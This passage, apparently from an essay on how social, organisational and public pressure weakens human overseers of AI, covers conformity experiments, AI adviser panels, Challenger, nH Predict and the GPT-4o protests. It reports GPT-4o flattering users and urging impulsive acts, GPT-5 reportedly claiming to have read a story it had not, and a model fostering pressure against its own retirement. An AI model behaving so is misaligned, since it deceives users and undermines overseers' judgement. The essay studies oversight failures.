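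| Anonymous, after writing their own answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.4 |
| Face to face, after writing their own answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.7 |

Normative influence can evidently affect people even when they answer anonymously from behind a partition. It is therefore doubtful that most of the influence was informational, although that is the simplest explanation for why anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. In an anonymous version with a prize, participants heard that the five best of twenty groups would win theatre tickets, and that every member's mistakes would count against the group. They made twice as many errors as participants in the ordinary anonymous version, even though accuracy was the best way to help their group. Seven of the 15 said without prompting that they had felt an obligation to the rest of the group, and nobody in the ordinary anonymous version mentioned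 one.

The method also has problems. Some participants did not realise that their answers were anonymous. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, a later paper on measuring the two influences, points out that such experiments are less sensitive because they compare different people in the public and private conditions. Answering in private while everyone else seems to answer in public may also affect participants.

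In the pooled evidence, answering privately reduces conformity less than one might expect. Bond found broadly similar levels of conformity in public and private answers. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing down an answer before seeing the others' reduced conformity much more than privacy did, even when participants knew that nobody would collect the sheet.

### Later experiments, money and politics

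Asch's participants were young American men in the early 1950s, and some critics attribute their conformity to the political climate of the time. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) collected 133 experiments that used his line task, with 4,627 participants from 17 countries. On average, participants gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time, and 25% in the experiments that copied Asch most closely. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It was higher in countries whose culture puts the group's goals ahead of the individual's, and higher when the lines were harder to tell apart.

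Conformity rates in more recent results are no lower. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which participants followed the majority in 35.4% of the critical rounds. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% of these participants followed the majority at least once, and people conformed more to a majority from their own group than to outsiders. The group effect is relevant to oversight because an overseer's colleagues usually belong to her own group.

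Participants in most of these experiments lost nothing by being wrong, which could explain why they gave in so easily. Franzen and Mader (2023) tested this in *The power of social influence* with 202 participants at the University of Bern, each seated with five people working for the researchers. Participants without a reward for accuracy gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time. Others earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. The reward removed only about a quarter of the effect, though a franc is a small sum and a larger one might have done more.

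Higher stakes may even increase conformity when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people tried to identify men they had briefly seen while two others gave wrong answers. The chance of a $20 prize cut conformity by about half on easy versions of the task and raised it on difficult ones. People who badly want to be right but can't tell what is right may look to others. The experiment was small, and other studies of incentives conflict. But the engineer faces a hard question with high stakes, so reminding her how much depends on her decision could make her rely more on her colleagues.

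Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the group's answers. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they should not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Because this gap compares people pushed in opposite directions, the shift from what they would have said on their own is probably smaller. Many participants may also have given little thought to such general questions before. Still, the result suggests that groups can sway opinions as well as factual judgements, and the decision to accept a risk is partly a matter of opinion.

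This research offers little help to a company that wants to hire only overseers who resist social pressure. Of the traits Franzen and Mader measured in Bern, only openness to experience reliably predicted who conformed, and they want that result replicated before anyone relies on it. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval were not reliable predictors.

### Most answers were correct

Asch's participants answered correctly nearly two thirds of the time under group pressure. His experiments are arguably about independence as much as yielding, and Asch thought so himself. In his 1956 account he complained that psychologists had neglected people's considerable ability to act on their convictions. Some participants who did not yield had come to believe that the group was right, but still reported what they saw because they considered it their duty.

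This is good evidence that people can resist a group, but it is less reassuring about oversight, because people who did the same task alone got almost every answer right. On the scale used earlier for the shock experiments, a rise in errors from 1% to 36.8% corresponds to a shift of about 2.0 standard deviations in the approval threshold. The shift is about 1.0 with a truthful partner. If the engineer's threshold moved by the same amounts, her chance of approving a harmful request would rise from 16% to 84% when she faced the group with no ally, and to 50% when she had one. These figures assume that reviewing payments works like comparing lines, which nobody has shown, and they treat all participants as alike.

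Participants differed greatly in how often they gave in, and each was fairly consistent from round to round. A company with four overseers might have one who never gives in and another who nearly always does. If any one of the four can approve a request, the person who wants it approved only has to find the overseer most likely to give in.

The experiments are also artificial, which could exaggerate the effect or understate it. Participants had little reason to care about the length of a line, whereas an overseer has a professional reason to care about fraud and might yield less often. But participants could also see the right answer, and some still yielded when the majority's line was seven inches off. A reviewer rarely has evidence that plain and might therefore yield more often.

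### Several AI advisers

An overseer can now ask several AI systems for a second opinion, and their agreement may influence her much as her colleagues' does. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this on 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant worked through 50 cases of one of three tasks, predicting from a short profile whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again.

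In the main study, 260 participants gave a first answer, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right in 35 of the 50 cases. The language model GPT-4o turned each tree's reasoning into a short explanation.

Three advisers were more useful than one on two of the three tasks. On income, for example, participants' average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers brought no further improvement, and a larger panel did not consistently make people more likely to follow its majority. Agreement within the panel had a much stronger effect. The table shows how often participants who first disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel switched to its answer.

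| Task | All five agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

There were only two possible answers, so when four of the five advisers disagreed with a participant, the fifth agreed. That one ally reduced switching by more than a third on the reoffending and dating questions, while the smaller drop on income was not statistically significant. In Asch's experiments, a truthful partner removed three quarters of the errors. The weaker effect here is reasonable because participants were guessing about strangers and could not see the answer for themselves, so the agreement of four advisers out of five was fair evidence.

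Following a unanimous panel was often sensible too. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will be right about 99% of the time when they all agree. The trees had all learned from the same 500 examples, so their agreement was weaker evidence than that, but unanimous panels of five were still highly accurate.

The harm appeared when the panel was wrong and the participant had been right. On the income task with three advisers, participants kept their correct answer 60% of the time if the panel was divided and only 21% if it was unanimous. The corresponding shares were 75% and 42% on the reoffending task, and 65% and 32% on the dating task. An overseer who has spotted a danger that every adviser missed is in the same position, and a company needs a human overseer most in such cases.

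Dissent could also reduce accuracy. On the reoffending task, participants who first disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel ended up with the right answer 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 37% of the time when one adviser dissented. The dissenter made them less willing to give up wrong answers. When the majority was right, they switched to its answer 35% of the time, compared with 68% when the panel was unanimous. They were no better at keeping right answers when the majority was wrong. When the panel split three to two, reading the advice did not improve accuracy on any task.

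In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, whether the advisers agreed depended on the case and was not randomized. They probably agreed more often about clear cases, so some of the differences in the table may come from the cases themselves.

The influence seems to have been mostly informational. Participants with three or five advisers rated the pressure they had felt from the AI between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, though a few wrote that they had felt obliged to go along with the majority. The other 88 participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These human features made no significant difference to participants' accuracy or to how often they followed the advice.

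Other experiments that Tsuchiya and Baba review had mixed results. In some, groups of AI characters that shared participants' identities made participants more willing to donate money or shifted their bias on social issues. But in one experiment on social questions, people treated the AI agents as search tools and did not take the agents' agreement as a sign of reliability. Larger panels can also provoke resistance on such questions. The type of question may explain the difference, since a question about a person's income has a factual answer and a social question doesn't. Approving a payment change is more like predicting an income, because the change either lets fraud through or doesn't.

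### Five colleagues and one summary

If five colleagues approve an engineer's change to payment code after reading the same AI-written summary, and none of them opens the code, their approvals may be weak evidence that the change is correct, because all five depend on the summary being accurate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer thinks the change is as likely to be harmful as harmless. Suppose also that a colleague who checks a change is three times as likely to endorse it if it is harmless as if it is harmful. If all five colleagues checked separately, their combined endorsements favour "harmless" by 3 to the fifth power, or 243 to 1, and the chance of harm falls to about 0.4%. If all five are repeating one summary that is as reliable as one colleague's check, the evidence stays at 3 to 1 and the chance of harm is 25%. If she treated those repeated endorsements as separate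 checks, she would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 60.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. If the colleagues each estimate how much the change will cost in fraud, and their errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of five colleagues' estimates is about as accurate as that of 1.7 independent ones, and adding more colleagues would never make it more accurate than the average of two independent ones.

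Because the five colleagues all read the same summary, their agreement counts as roughly one piece of evidence. That count could be slightly too low, because any of the five could have noticed a mistake, and one of them may know the fraud system well. But none of them could notice an omission unless they already knew what was missing. The count is too high if the engineer has read the summary herself, because she has already taken it into account and her colleagues' agreement adds almost nothing.

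Knowing this may not free her from its influence. Many of the people who gave in to Asch's groups did so even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first person to speak. There is some evidence that people can make the adjustment. Bond cites a 1977 experiment by Wilder, in which people had less influence when participants thought of them as a discussion group rather than as separate individuals, even though those people had formed their opinions before any discussion. Five thumbs-up in a row look like five separate opinions, and the engineer can find out whether they are by asking each colleague what they looked at.

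### Groups and the first premise

The first premise was that overseers under pressure sometimes approve what they would refuse on the evidence alone. For people in general, the support from group experiments is about as strong as for any finding in social psychology. Participants judge the same lines with and without a group, so differences in the evidence can't explain the errors. Researchers have found the same result over seven decades and in many countries.

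The evidence for conformity is weaker for people whose job is to refuse. In Lord and DeZoort's study, auditors gave way to a superior's instruction but not significantly to pressure from peers. Their training may give them firmer grounds for refusing, or colleagues may matter less to them than bosses. Bond and Smith found no difference in conformity between students and other participants, but only 15 of their 133 experiments used non-students, and the task was still comparing lines.

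None of these experiments tested an overseer approving an AI system's action in front of colleagues. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect colleagues to influence an overseer less reliably than a manager does. Their influence is probably strongest when they are unanimous and the overseer has no clear evidence of her own, which is the engineer's situation with the payment change.

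## Targets, deadlines and discipline at work

Suppose nobody had written to the engineer about the payment change. Her company still counts the changes she holds up for more than a day and includes the number in her annual review. She can approve a change with one click, but to refuse it she has to write a justification and meet with the people who wanted it. The last reviewer who blocked a release missed out on a bonus. Approving is the easier choice, even though nobody has told her to approve anything.

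Under *organisational pressure*, pay, quotas, schedules and the consequences of being the one who objects all favour approval, although nobody orders a particular one. This differs from obedience, in which the overseer acts on a command or a hint about the request in front of her, and from a plain lack of time. Another two hours will help an overseer who is only short of time to decide better, but one under organisational pressure will still know that a refusal counts against her. A deadline can cause both organisational pressure and a lack of time.

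Organisational pressure resembles bribery and threats because it changes what the overseer personally stands to gain or lose. But a bribe or a threat is tied to one request, while a target covers all of her decisions, and managers often set it for sensible reasons. Milgram's participants obeyed less once the experimenter had left the room, but a target still influences the overseer when her manager is away, because it counts towards her annual review.

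Even an overseer who isn't timid may give way if doing so serves her own interests. In the earlier threshold example, refusing every request above 1 was right if approving a harmful request was 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Suppose the overseer is held fully responsible for every mistaken refusal, but her company traces only one in four harmful approvals back to her. For her, a harmful approval is then only 4.75 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, so her best threshold rises from 1 to about 1.7. At that threshold, she would catch 62% of harmful requests instead of 84%.

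### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, failed. The evening before, Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch, then reversed its advice. The people involved testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, so the reversal can be traced step by step.

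1. In the afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah met because forecasters expected a very cold night. The temperature at launch would be about 26°F. On the coldest earlier launch the O-rings had been at 53°F, and a lot of soot had got past the first seal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked for the recommendation to be an engineering decision and not a programme management one.
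2. At 8:45 p.m. the engineers presented their charts to NASA by teleconference. Roger Boisjoly explained that cold, hard rubber might seal the joint too slowly. Asked to put a figure on the danger, he said he couldn't. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F.
3. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said that he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.
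4. At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching once more, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they were getting nowhere. Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".
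5. Lund, Mason and two other managers settled the matter without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The officials who made the final decision to launch did not hear about this argument. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

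Nobody at NASA ordered Thiokol to change its advice, and Hardy expressly left it with a veto. People most often quote Mulloy's question about whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April as proof of schedule pressure, but its context is disputed. Mulloy testified that he may have used some of those words while objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and he doubted anyone in Utah had heard them. Mason said neither this remark nor Hardy's had made much difference to him, but Boisjoly felt his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch.

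Lund's testimony is the most revealing because he was the one who changed his mind. Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, which is an example of informational influence. He also described a reversal in the burden of proof. Thiokol had always needed to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". His engineers couldn't do that, and it took him several days to notice the reversal.

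Almost no objector could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that most of the seals had held even on the day of the accident, so a proof that they would fail would have been wrong. In the threshold example, an overseer who demanded near-certainty might refuse only one harmless request in 1,000, but would then catch only about 14% of the harmful ones.

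### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the launch differently in her 1996 book, attributing it to the *normalization of deviance*, a process in which departures from an organisation's norms, such as its safety rules, become an ingrained part of how it works. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how this happened with the O-rings. Engineers found damage, made a repair and saw the shuttle return safely, and after enough repetitions NASA regarded the problem as an acceptable risk. The Field Guide's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, describes how Vaughan set out to refute the familiar story that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers.

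Much of the record supports Vaughan. NASA had classed the seals since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after more damage, it placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying at ordinary temperatures. The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk, so its view on this point was closer to Vaughan's than the familiar story suggests. Lund's failure to notice the switched roles also makes it hard to believe that he knowingly gambled with lives.

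Normalization explains less well why Thiokol opposed the launch at nine o'clock and agreed to it at eleven. The managers did discuss some evidence during the break, when Mason recalled tests in which O-rings had still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. Those tests concerned how much damage a seal could take, but the engineers' main worry was how slowly a cold seal would move. Boisjoly said that no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching.

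The two explanations fit together. Years of flying with damaged seals had made launching the default, so the engineers had to argue for an exception in front of a displeased customer. If Mulloy and Hardy had accepted the first recommendation, there would have been no break and no reversal. Their challenge therefore mattered, but it combined technical arguments with disapproval, and we can't tell from the testimony how much effect each had.

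### Case managers and nH Predict

Unlike anyone at Thiokol, the staff of NaviHealth were supervising an algorithm, although it is much simpler than a modern AI agent. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient leaving hospital with six million earlier patients and estimates how many days that patient will need in a nursing home.

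Case managers, who are mostly nurses and therapists, run the software and review each patient's progress. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), they are allowed to approve a longer stay but not to deny one. If they can't approve it, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, and the physician decides. Case managers oversee the software's prediction because they can judge that a patient needs a longer stay than it estimated.

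Most of what the public knows about the pressure on them comes from Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. The patients and families suing UnitedHealth make similar allegations in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp et al., 2026).

| Claim | Basis | UnitedHealth's reply |
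|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth set targets for keeping stays close to the prediction: within 3% in 2022 and under 1% in 2023 | Documented in internal papers that Ross and Herman obtained | The 1% target uses company-wide data and is one of several measures |
| Staff who departed from the prediction risked discipline or dismissal | Alleged by former employees and in the lawsuit | Reviews of staff consider many factors, mainly the quality of their work |
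| The prediction in effect decided when payment stopped | Alleged by former employees and in the lawsuit | False: only physicians deny care, using Medicare's criteria |

A margin of 1% allows very few extra days across one case manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients one morning, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and the margin would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. An association of nursing homes told a Senate investigation about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would use more than three times the group's margin, unless others left early.

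Even a case manager who made no mistakes would often miss the target through bad luck. If the predictions were right on average and actual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure), a group of 27 patients would exceed the margin about 46% of the time, and a group of 500 about 32%. Luck would largely even out across a whole company, so it matters whether UnitedHealth used the target to judge individuals in isolation, which it denies. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told Ross and Herman that her managers held her personally to the number.

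Lynch lost her job in 2023. She said the reasons included the length-of-stay target, other performance goals and late paperwork, so her dismissal doesn't prove that the company fired people for departing from the prediction. Other former employees described milder consequences. Managers asked for explanations when a patient stayed longer than predicted, and suggested that staff who repeatedly sought extensions might need retraining. One training document included a suggested reply to nursing homes that resisted a discharge: "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

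Some of the problems had causes other than organisational pressure, such as lack of time. The case manager with 27 patients had up to 40 in one week and said that nobody could process that many properly. In 2021, employees complained that physicians were ending payment for patients whom the employees had marked as not ready to leave. A supervisor answered that one of the physicians wasn't necessarily reading everything the employees wrote. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read the whole file. If the employees were right, a patient could lose coverage even when the case manager resisted the target.

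Several former employees thought the software was useful and objected only to how their managers applied it. Riebel and colleagues also cite a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. One would expect such a rise if staff were under pressure to follow the predictions. It could also have other causes, and UnitedHealth points out that the Senate investigators looked at several other tools.

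The lawsuit began in November 2023 and hasn't settled the question. In February 2025 the court dismissed all but two claims, both based on patients' insurance contract, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth then resisted handing over records about case managers' performance, arguing that case managers don't deny care. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, called those records directly relevant and required the company to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers, going back to November 2017. The order deferred the question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

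By August 2026 neither side had taken testimony from witnesses about the facts, and UnitedHealth Group again called the central allegation false in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to add a defence and gave the patients' side until 14 October to disclose its experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

### Release decisions at AI companies

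Before an AI company releases a new model, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. That one approval covers everything the model will do for its users, and the company can lose customers if it delays. There is less public evidence of pressure on these decisions than there is for Challenger or nH Predict, and most of it comes from current and former employees.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess new models from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true. Automated tests save time, but they mostly find problems that somebody thought to test for.

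Some of OpenAI's staff had complained about its priorities a year earlier. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike was describing the company's general priorities and did not name a release that somebody had approved under pressure. He resigned in protest rather than giving in to pressure, but resignations may leave a company with fewer people who are inclined to object.

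The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that its employees already had an anonymous hotline. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they expected to suffer for objecting openly.

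These accounts show that some staff thought commercial aims were taking priority over safety. None identifies a reviewer who approved a release she would have refused without the pressure, but the staff's concerns are a reason to look for such cases.

### Exposure and its effects

The argument's second premise was that people who approve AI actions are exposed to pressure. The case managers were, whichever side wins the lawsuit. UnitedHealth doesn't deny that the 1% target existed, and NaviHealth's spokesperson said that supervisors would look into why somebody missed it. A case manager who knows this has a personal reason to stay close to the software's prediction, even if nobody ever mentions a particular patient. Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that this kind of pressure isn't limited to health insurance, since developers complained of productivity pressures when reviewing AI-assisted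 code.

We don't know how common this is. Cases like these become public when something goes badly wrong or somebody sues, and no commission writes a report about an overseer who quietly resists a target. The Challenger case makes it doubtful that seniority is much protection, since Lund was a vice president with a veto and had about ten engineers in the room.

Whether exposure changes decisions is a separate question that falls under the first premise. For nH Predict, researchers could compare the stays that case managers approved for similar patients before and after the company tightened the target from 3% to 1%. The comparison would be stronger if it included case managers whose target didn't change over the same period. The records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce might show which target each case manager was held to and when.

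## Complaints and campaigns by users and the public

*Audience pressure* occurs when people affected by a decision, or merely watching, make refusal unpleasant. The customer waiting for a refund can't give the engineer orders and has no say over her bonus, but can write a third time, in capitals, and copy in a journalist. If the engineer keeps refusing the payment change, her name may end up in a news story about a retailer that won't give refunds.

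An angry complaint can still contain evidence. A customer's third email adds nothing if it only repeats her first, but if she mentions that the money went to an account she closed last year, that is a new fact and worth checking, however rudely she puts it.

The number of complaints can also be evidence, depending on what the engineer wants to know. Forty separate reports of missing refunds show how widespread the problem is, while forty copies of the same forum paragraph mainly show that forty people care about it. In either case, she can't tell from the number whether the change would let fraud through.

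Complaints are also a one-sided sample, even when they are all honest. People hurt by a refusal know it and can write in, but the people who would lose money to fraud if she approved the change don't yet know they would be affected.

### Why overseers should answer to the public

A good overseer can be persuaded by complaints. People who live with an AI system's decisions often know things about them that its overseers don't, and they deserve a hearing even when they know nothing new, because they bear the consequences. An overseer may also be mistaken, or too close to the company that employs her, and then correction has to come from outside.

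Protest may be the only way users can influence a company. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit*, where dissatisfied people leave a service, and *voice*, where they stay and try to change it. When leaving is too hard and the company offers no useful way to object, users are more likely to protest together. A campaign may therefore be loud because its members tried quieter methods and failed.

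Some questions depend partly on what people want. Technical analysis cannot settle how long honest customers should wait to prevent a given amount of fraud. If most of them would rather accept more fraud than wait a day, the retailer should take that into account. To find out, it would need a fair count, such as a customer survey, because a campaign includes only the people who joined it. Who bears the risk also matters, because customers can reasonably accept a risk to their own money but have less right to accept one on behalf of strangers.

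The public can therefore have a say in the rules and demand that a refusal be explained and reviewed. A refusal that angers people is worth reviewing, but their anger alone is a poor reason to reverse it.

### Football referees and empty stadiums

Football referees make professional judgements in front of crowds that openly favour one side. They also decide how much time to add at the end of a match for stoppages. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism under social pressure*, found that referees ended close matches sooner when the home team was ahead and let them run longer when it was behind. Referees showed no such bias in matches that weren't close, where a few extra minutes would hardly matter. The bias also changed when the rewards for winning went up.

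Garicano and colleagues concluded that referees were trying to satisfy the crowd. Some of the difference could have other causes. For example, visitors protecting a lead may waste more time than a home team would, and the referee should then add more.

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a better test, because leagues played in empty stadiums. *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2020) compared matches with and without spectators within the 2019–20 season. Referees gave visiting teams fewer yellow cards (official warnings) when the stands were empty. *Home advantage mediated (HAM) by referee bias and team performance during covid* reports the average changes per match without spectators.

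| | Home team | Visiting team |
|---|---|---|
| Fouls called | +0.78 | −0.05 |
| Yellow cards | +0.11 | −0.34 |
| Red cards (dismissals) | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Some of these changes may come from the players. *Covid-19 Has Turned Home Advantage Into Home Disadvantage* cites a study of 15 European leagues in which home teams played worse in empty stadiums. A team that is playing worse may spend more time defending and commit more fouls, which a referee would be right to penalise. That could explain the extra home-team fouls in the table.

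That explanation doesn't account as easily for the visitors' cards. Referees called almost as many fouls on visitors as before but gave them about a third of a card less per match, which suggests that the crowd had been affecting the referees. The visitors' fouls may also have become milder, since *No Fans–No Pressure* cites research in which players were calmer without spectators. But in that study, home teams got more yellow cards for fouls when there were no spectators, while visitors got about the same number. The home team lost some of its advantage in both studies, but the results differ on whether crowds reduce cards for the home team or increase them for visitors.

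Match results are even less useful for judging referees, because they also depend on the players. *The cauldron has cooled down* reviewed 26 studies, of which 20 found a smaller home advantage without fans and six found no change.

Basketball offers a way around the problem because the NBA, the main North American league, reviews its referees' decisions in the last two minutes of close games and publishes which ones were wrong. A change in how teams play therefore matters less. *Implicit Biases in Refereeing* (2022) finds from these reviews that home teams benefited from about 146 more decisions than expected, a gap of 1.2 percentage points between home and visiting teams. The bias disappeared in the seasons during and after the pandemic, but it isn't clear whether the empty arenas caused this or the bias was already fading.

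The effect on any single decision seems small. *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias* (Reade, Schreyer and Singleton, 2021) examined football matches played behind closed doors and found that visitors received one caution fewer for every 22 fouls, a drop of about 4.5 percentage points in the chance that a foul drew a caution. If referees normally cautioned visitors for 15% of their fouls (an assumed figure), the crowd was shifting the referees' threshold by about 0.2 standard deviations, a tenth of the shift in Asch's line experiments. The same shift would raise the engineer's chance of approving a harmful request from 16% to about 21%.

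An engineer in her first public controversy might be more affected by pressure than referees, who have training, a rulebook and years of experience making unpopular decisions.

### The protests over GPT-4o

In April 2025, before anyone had protested, OpenAI let users' approval of an AI model outweigh experts' doubts. The company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the release "the wrong call". The users hadn't pressed for anything. Their approval showed that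 they enjoyed the model, but OpenAI gave it too much weight as evidence that the model was good for them.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT without a transition period. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

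Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o protest. In about 13% of them, users described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and in about 27% they described an emotional attachment to it. Many users also objected to losing the choice. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that described the loss of choice more mildly or didn't mention it. Only 31 posts used such words, so the difference is suggestive at best.

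*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts collected from the hashtag up to March 2026. In about 40% of the posts with interpretable text, users gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. Among these posts, the most common reasons were trust and an ongoing relationship (37%), the model's style and the quality of its answers (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equal replacement (28%). Demands that OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility appeared in more posts than demands for the model's return. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu's checks on its reliability are still incomplete.

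Many of the posts came from the same people. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts and those Wu studied came from 6,270, at a time when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. Many people who missed GPT-4o probably never used the hashtag, so these figures don't measure how many cared. But counting accounts is still a better way to judge the size of a campaign than counting posts.

Some of the complaints contained facts that OpenAI could use. One person who ran a creative business told the company that losing the model without notice had been a heavy blow. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes another who reported that GPT-5 had pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't. Others called the decision cruel or mourned a friend. Those posts were evidence of how attached people had become, but it was unclear what OpenAI should do about it. Strong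 attachment is a reason to give people more time, but it was also part of what worried the model's critics. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, in which case the model has helped create the pressure on the people reviewing it.

### Correction or surrender?

Altman conceded that suddenly removing models that people relied on for work "was a mistake", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On this account, the company had overlooked a drawback of the removal, and users pointed it out.

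That is convincing if OpenAI removed GPT-4o to spare users a confusing choice of models, which was one of its aims with GPT-5. But shortly before GPT-5's launch, the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If it removed the model for safety, a day of protest could have given it little evidence about whether the model was safe, and the reversal looks more like giving in to pressure. The public record doesn't establish which reason mattered more.

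OpenAI could also have been right to restore the model temporarily while it reduced the danger. By late September 2025, ChatGPT was switching some sensitive conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users objected to this as well in many #keep4o posts.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on 13 February, and the number of #keep4o posts rose to its highest level. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions. In their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the campaigners accused the company of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice, and two weeks is short notice. But OpenAI had improved the replacement's personality in response to the first protest, and this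 time it didn't back down.

OpenAI's public explanation was that these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying users could choose the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. According to people the Journal interviewed, officials said inside the company that another reason was the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone.

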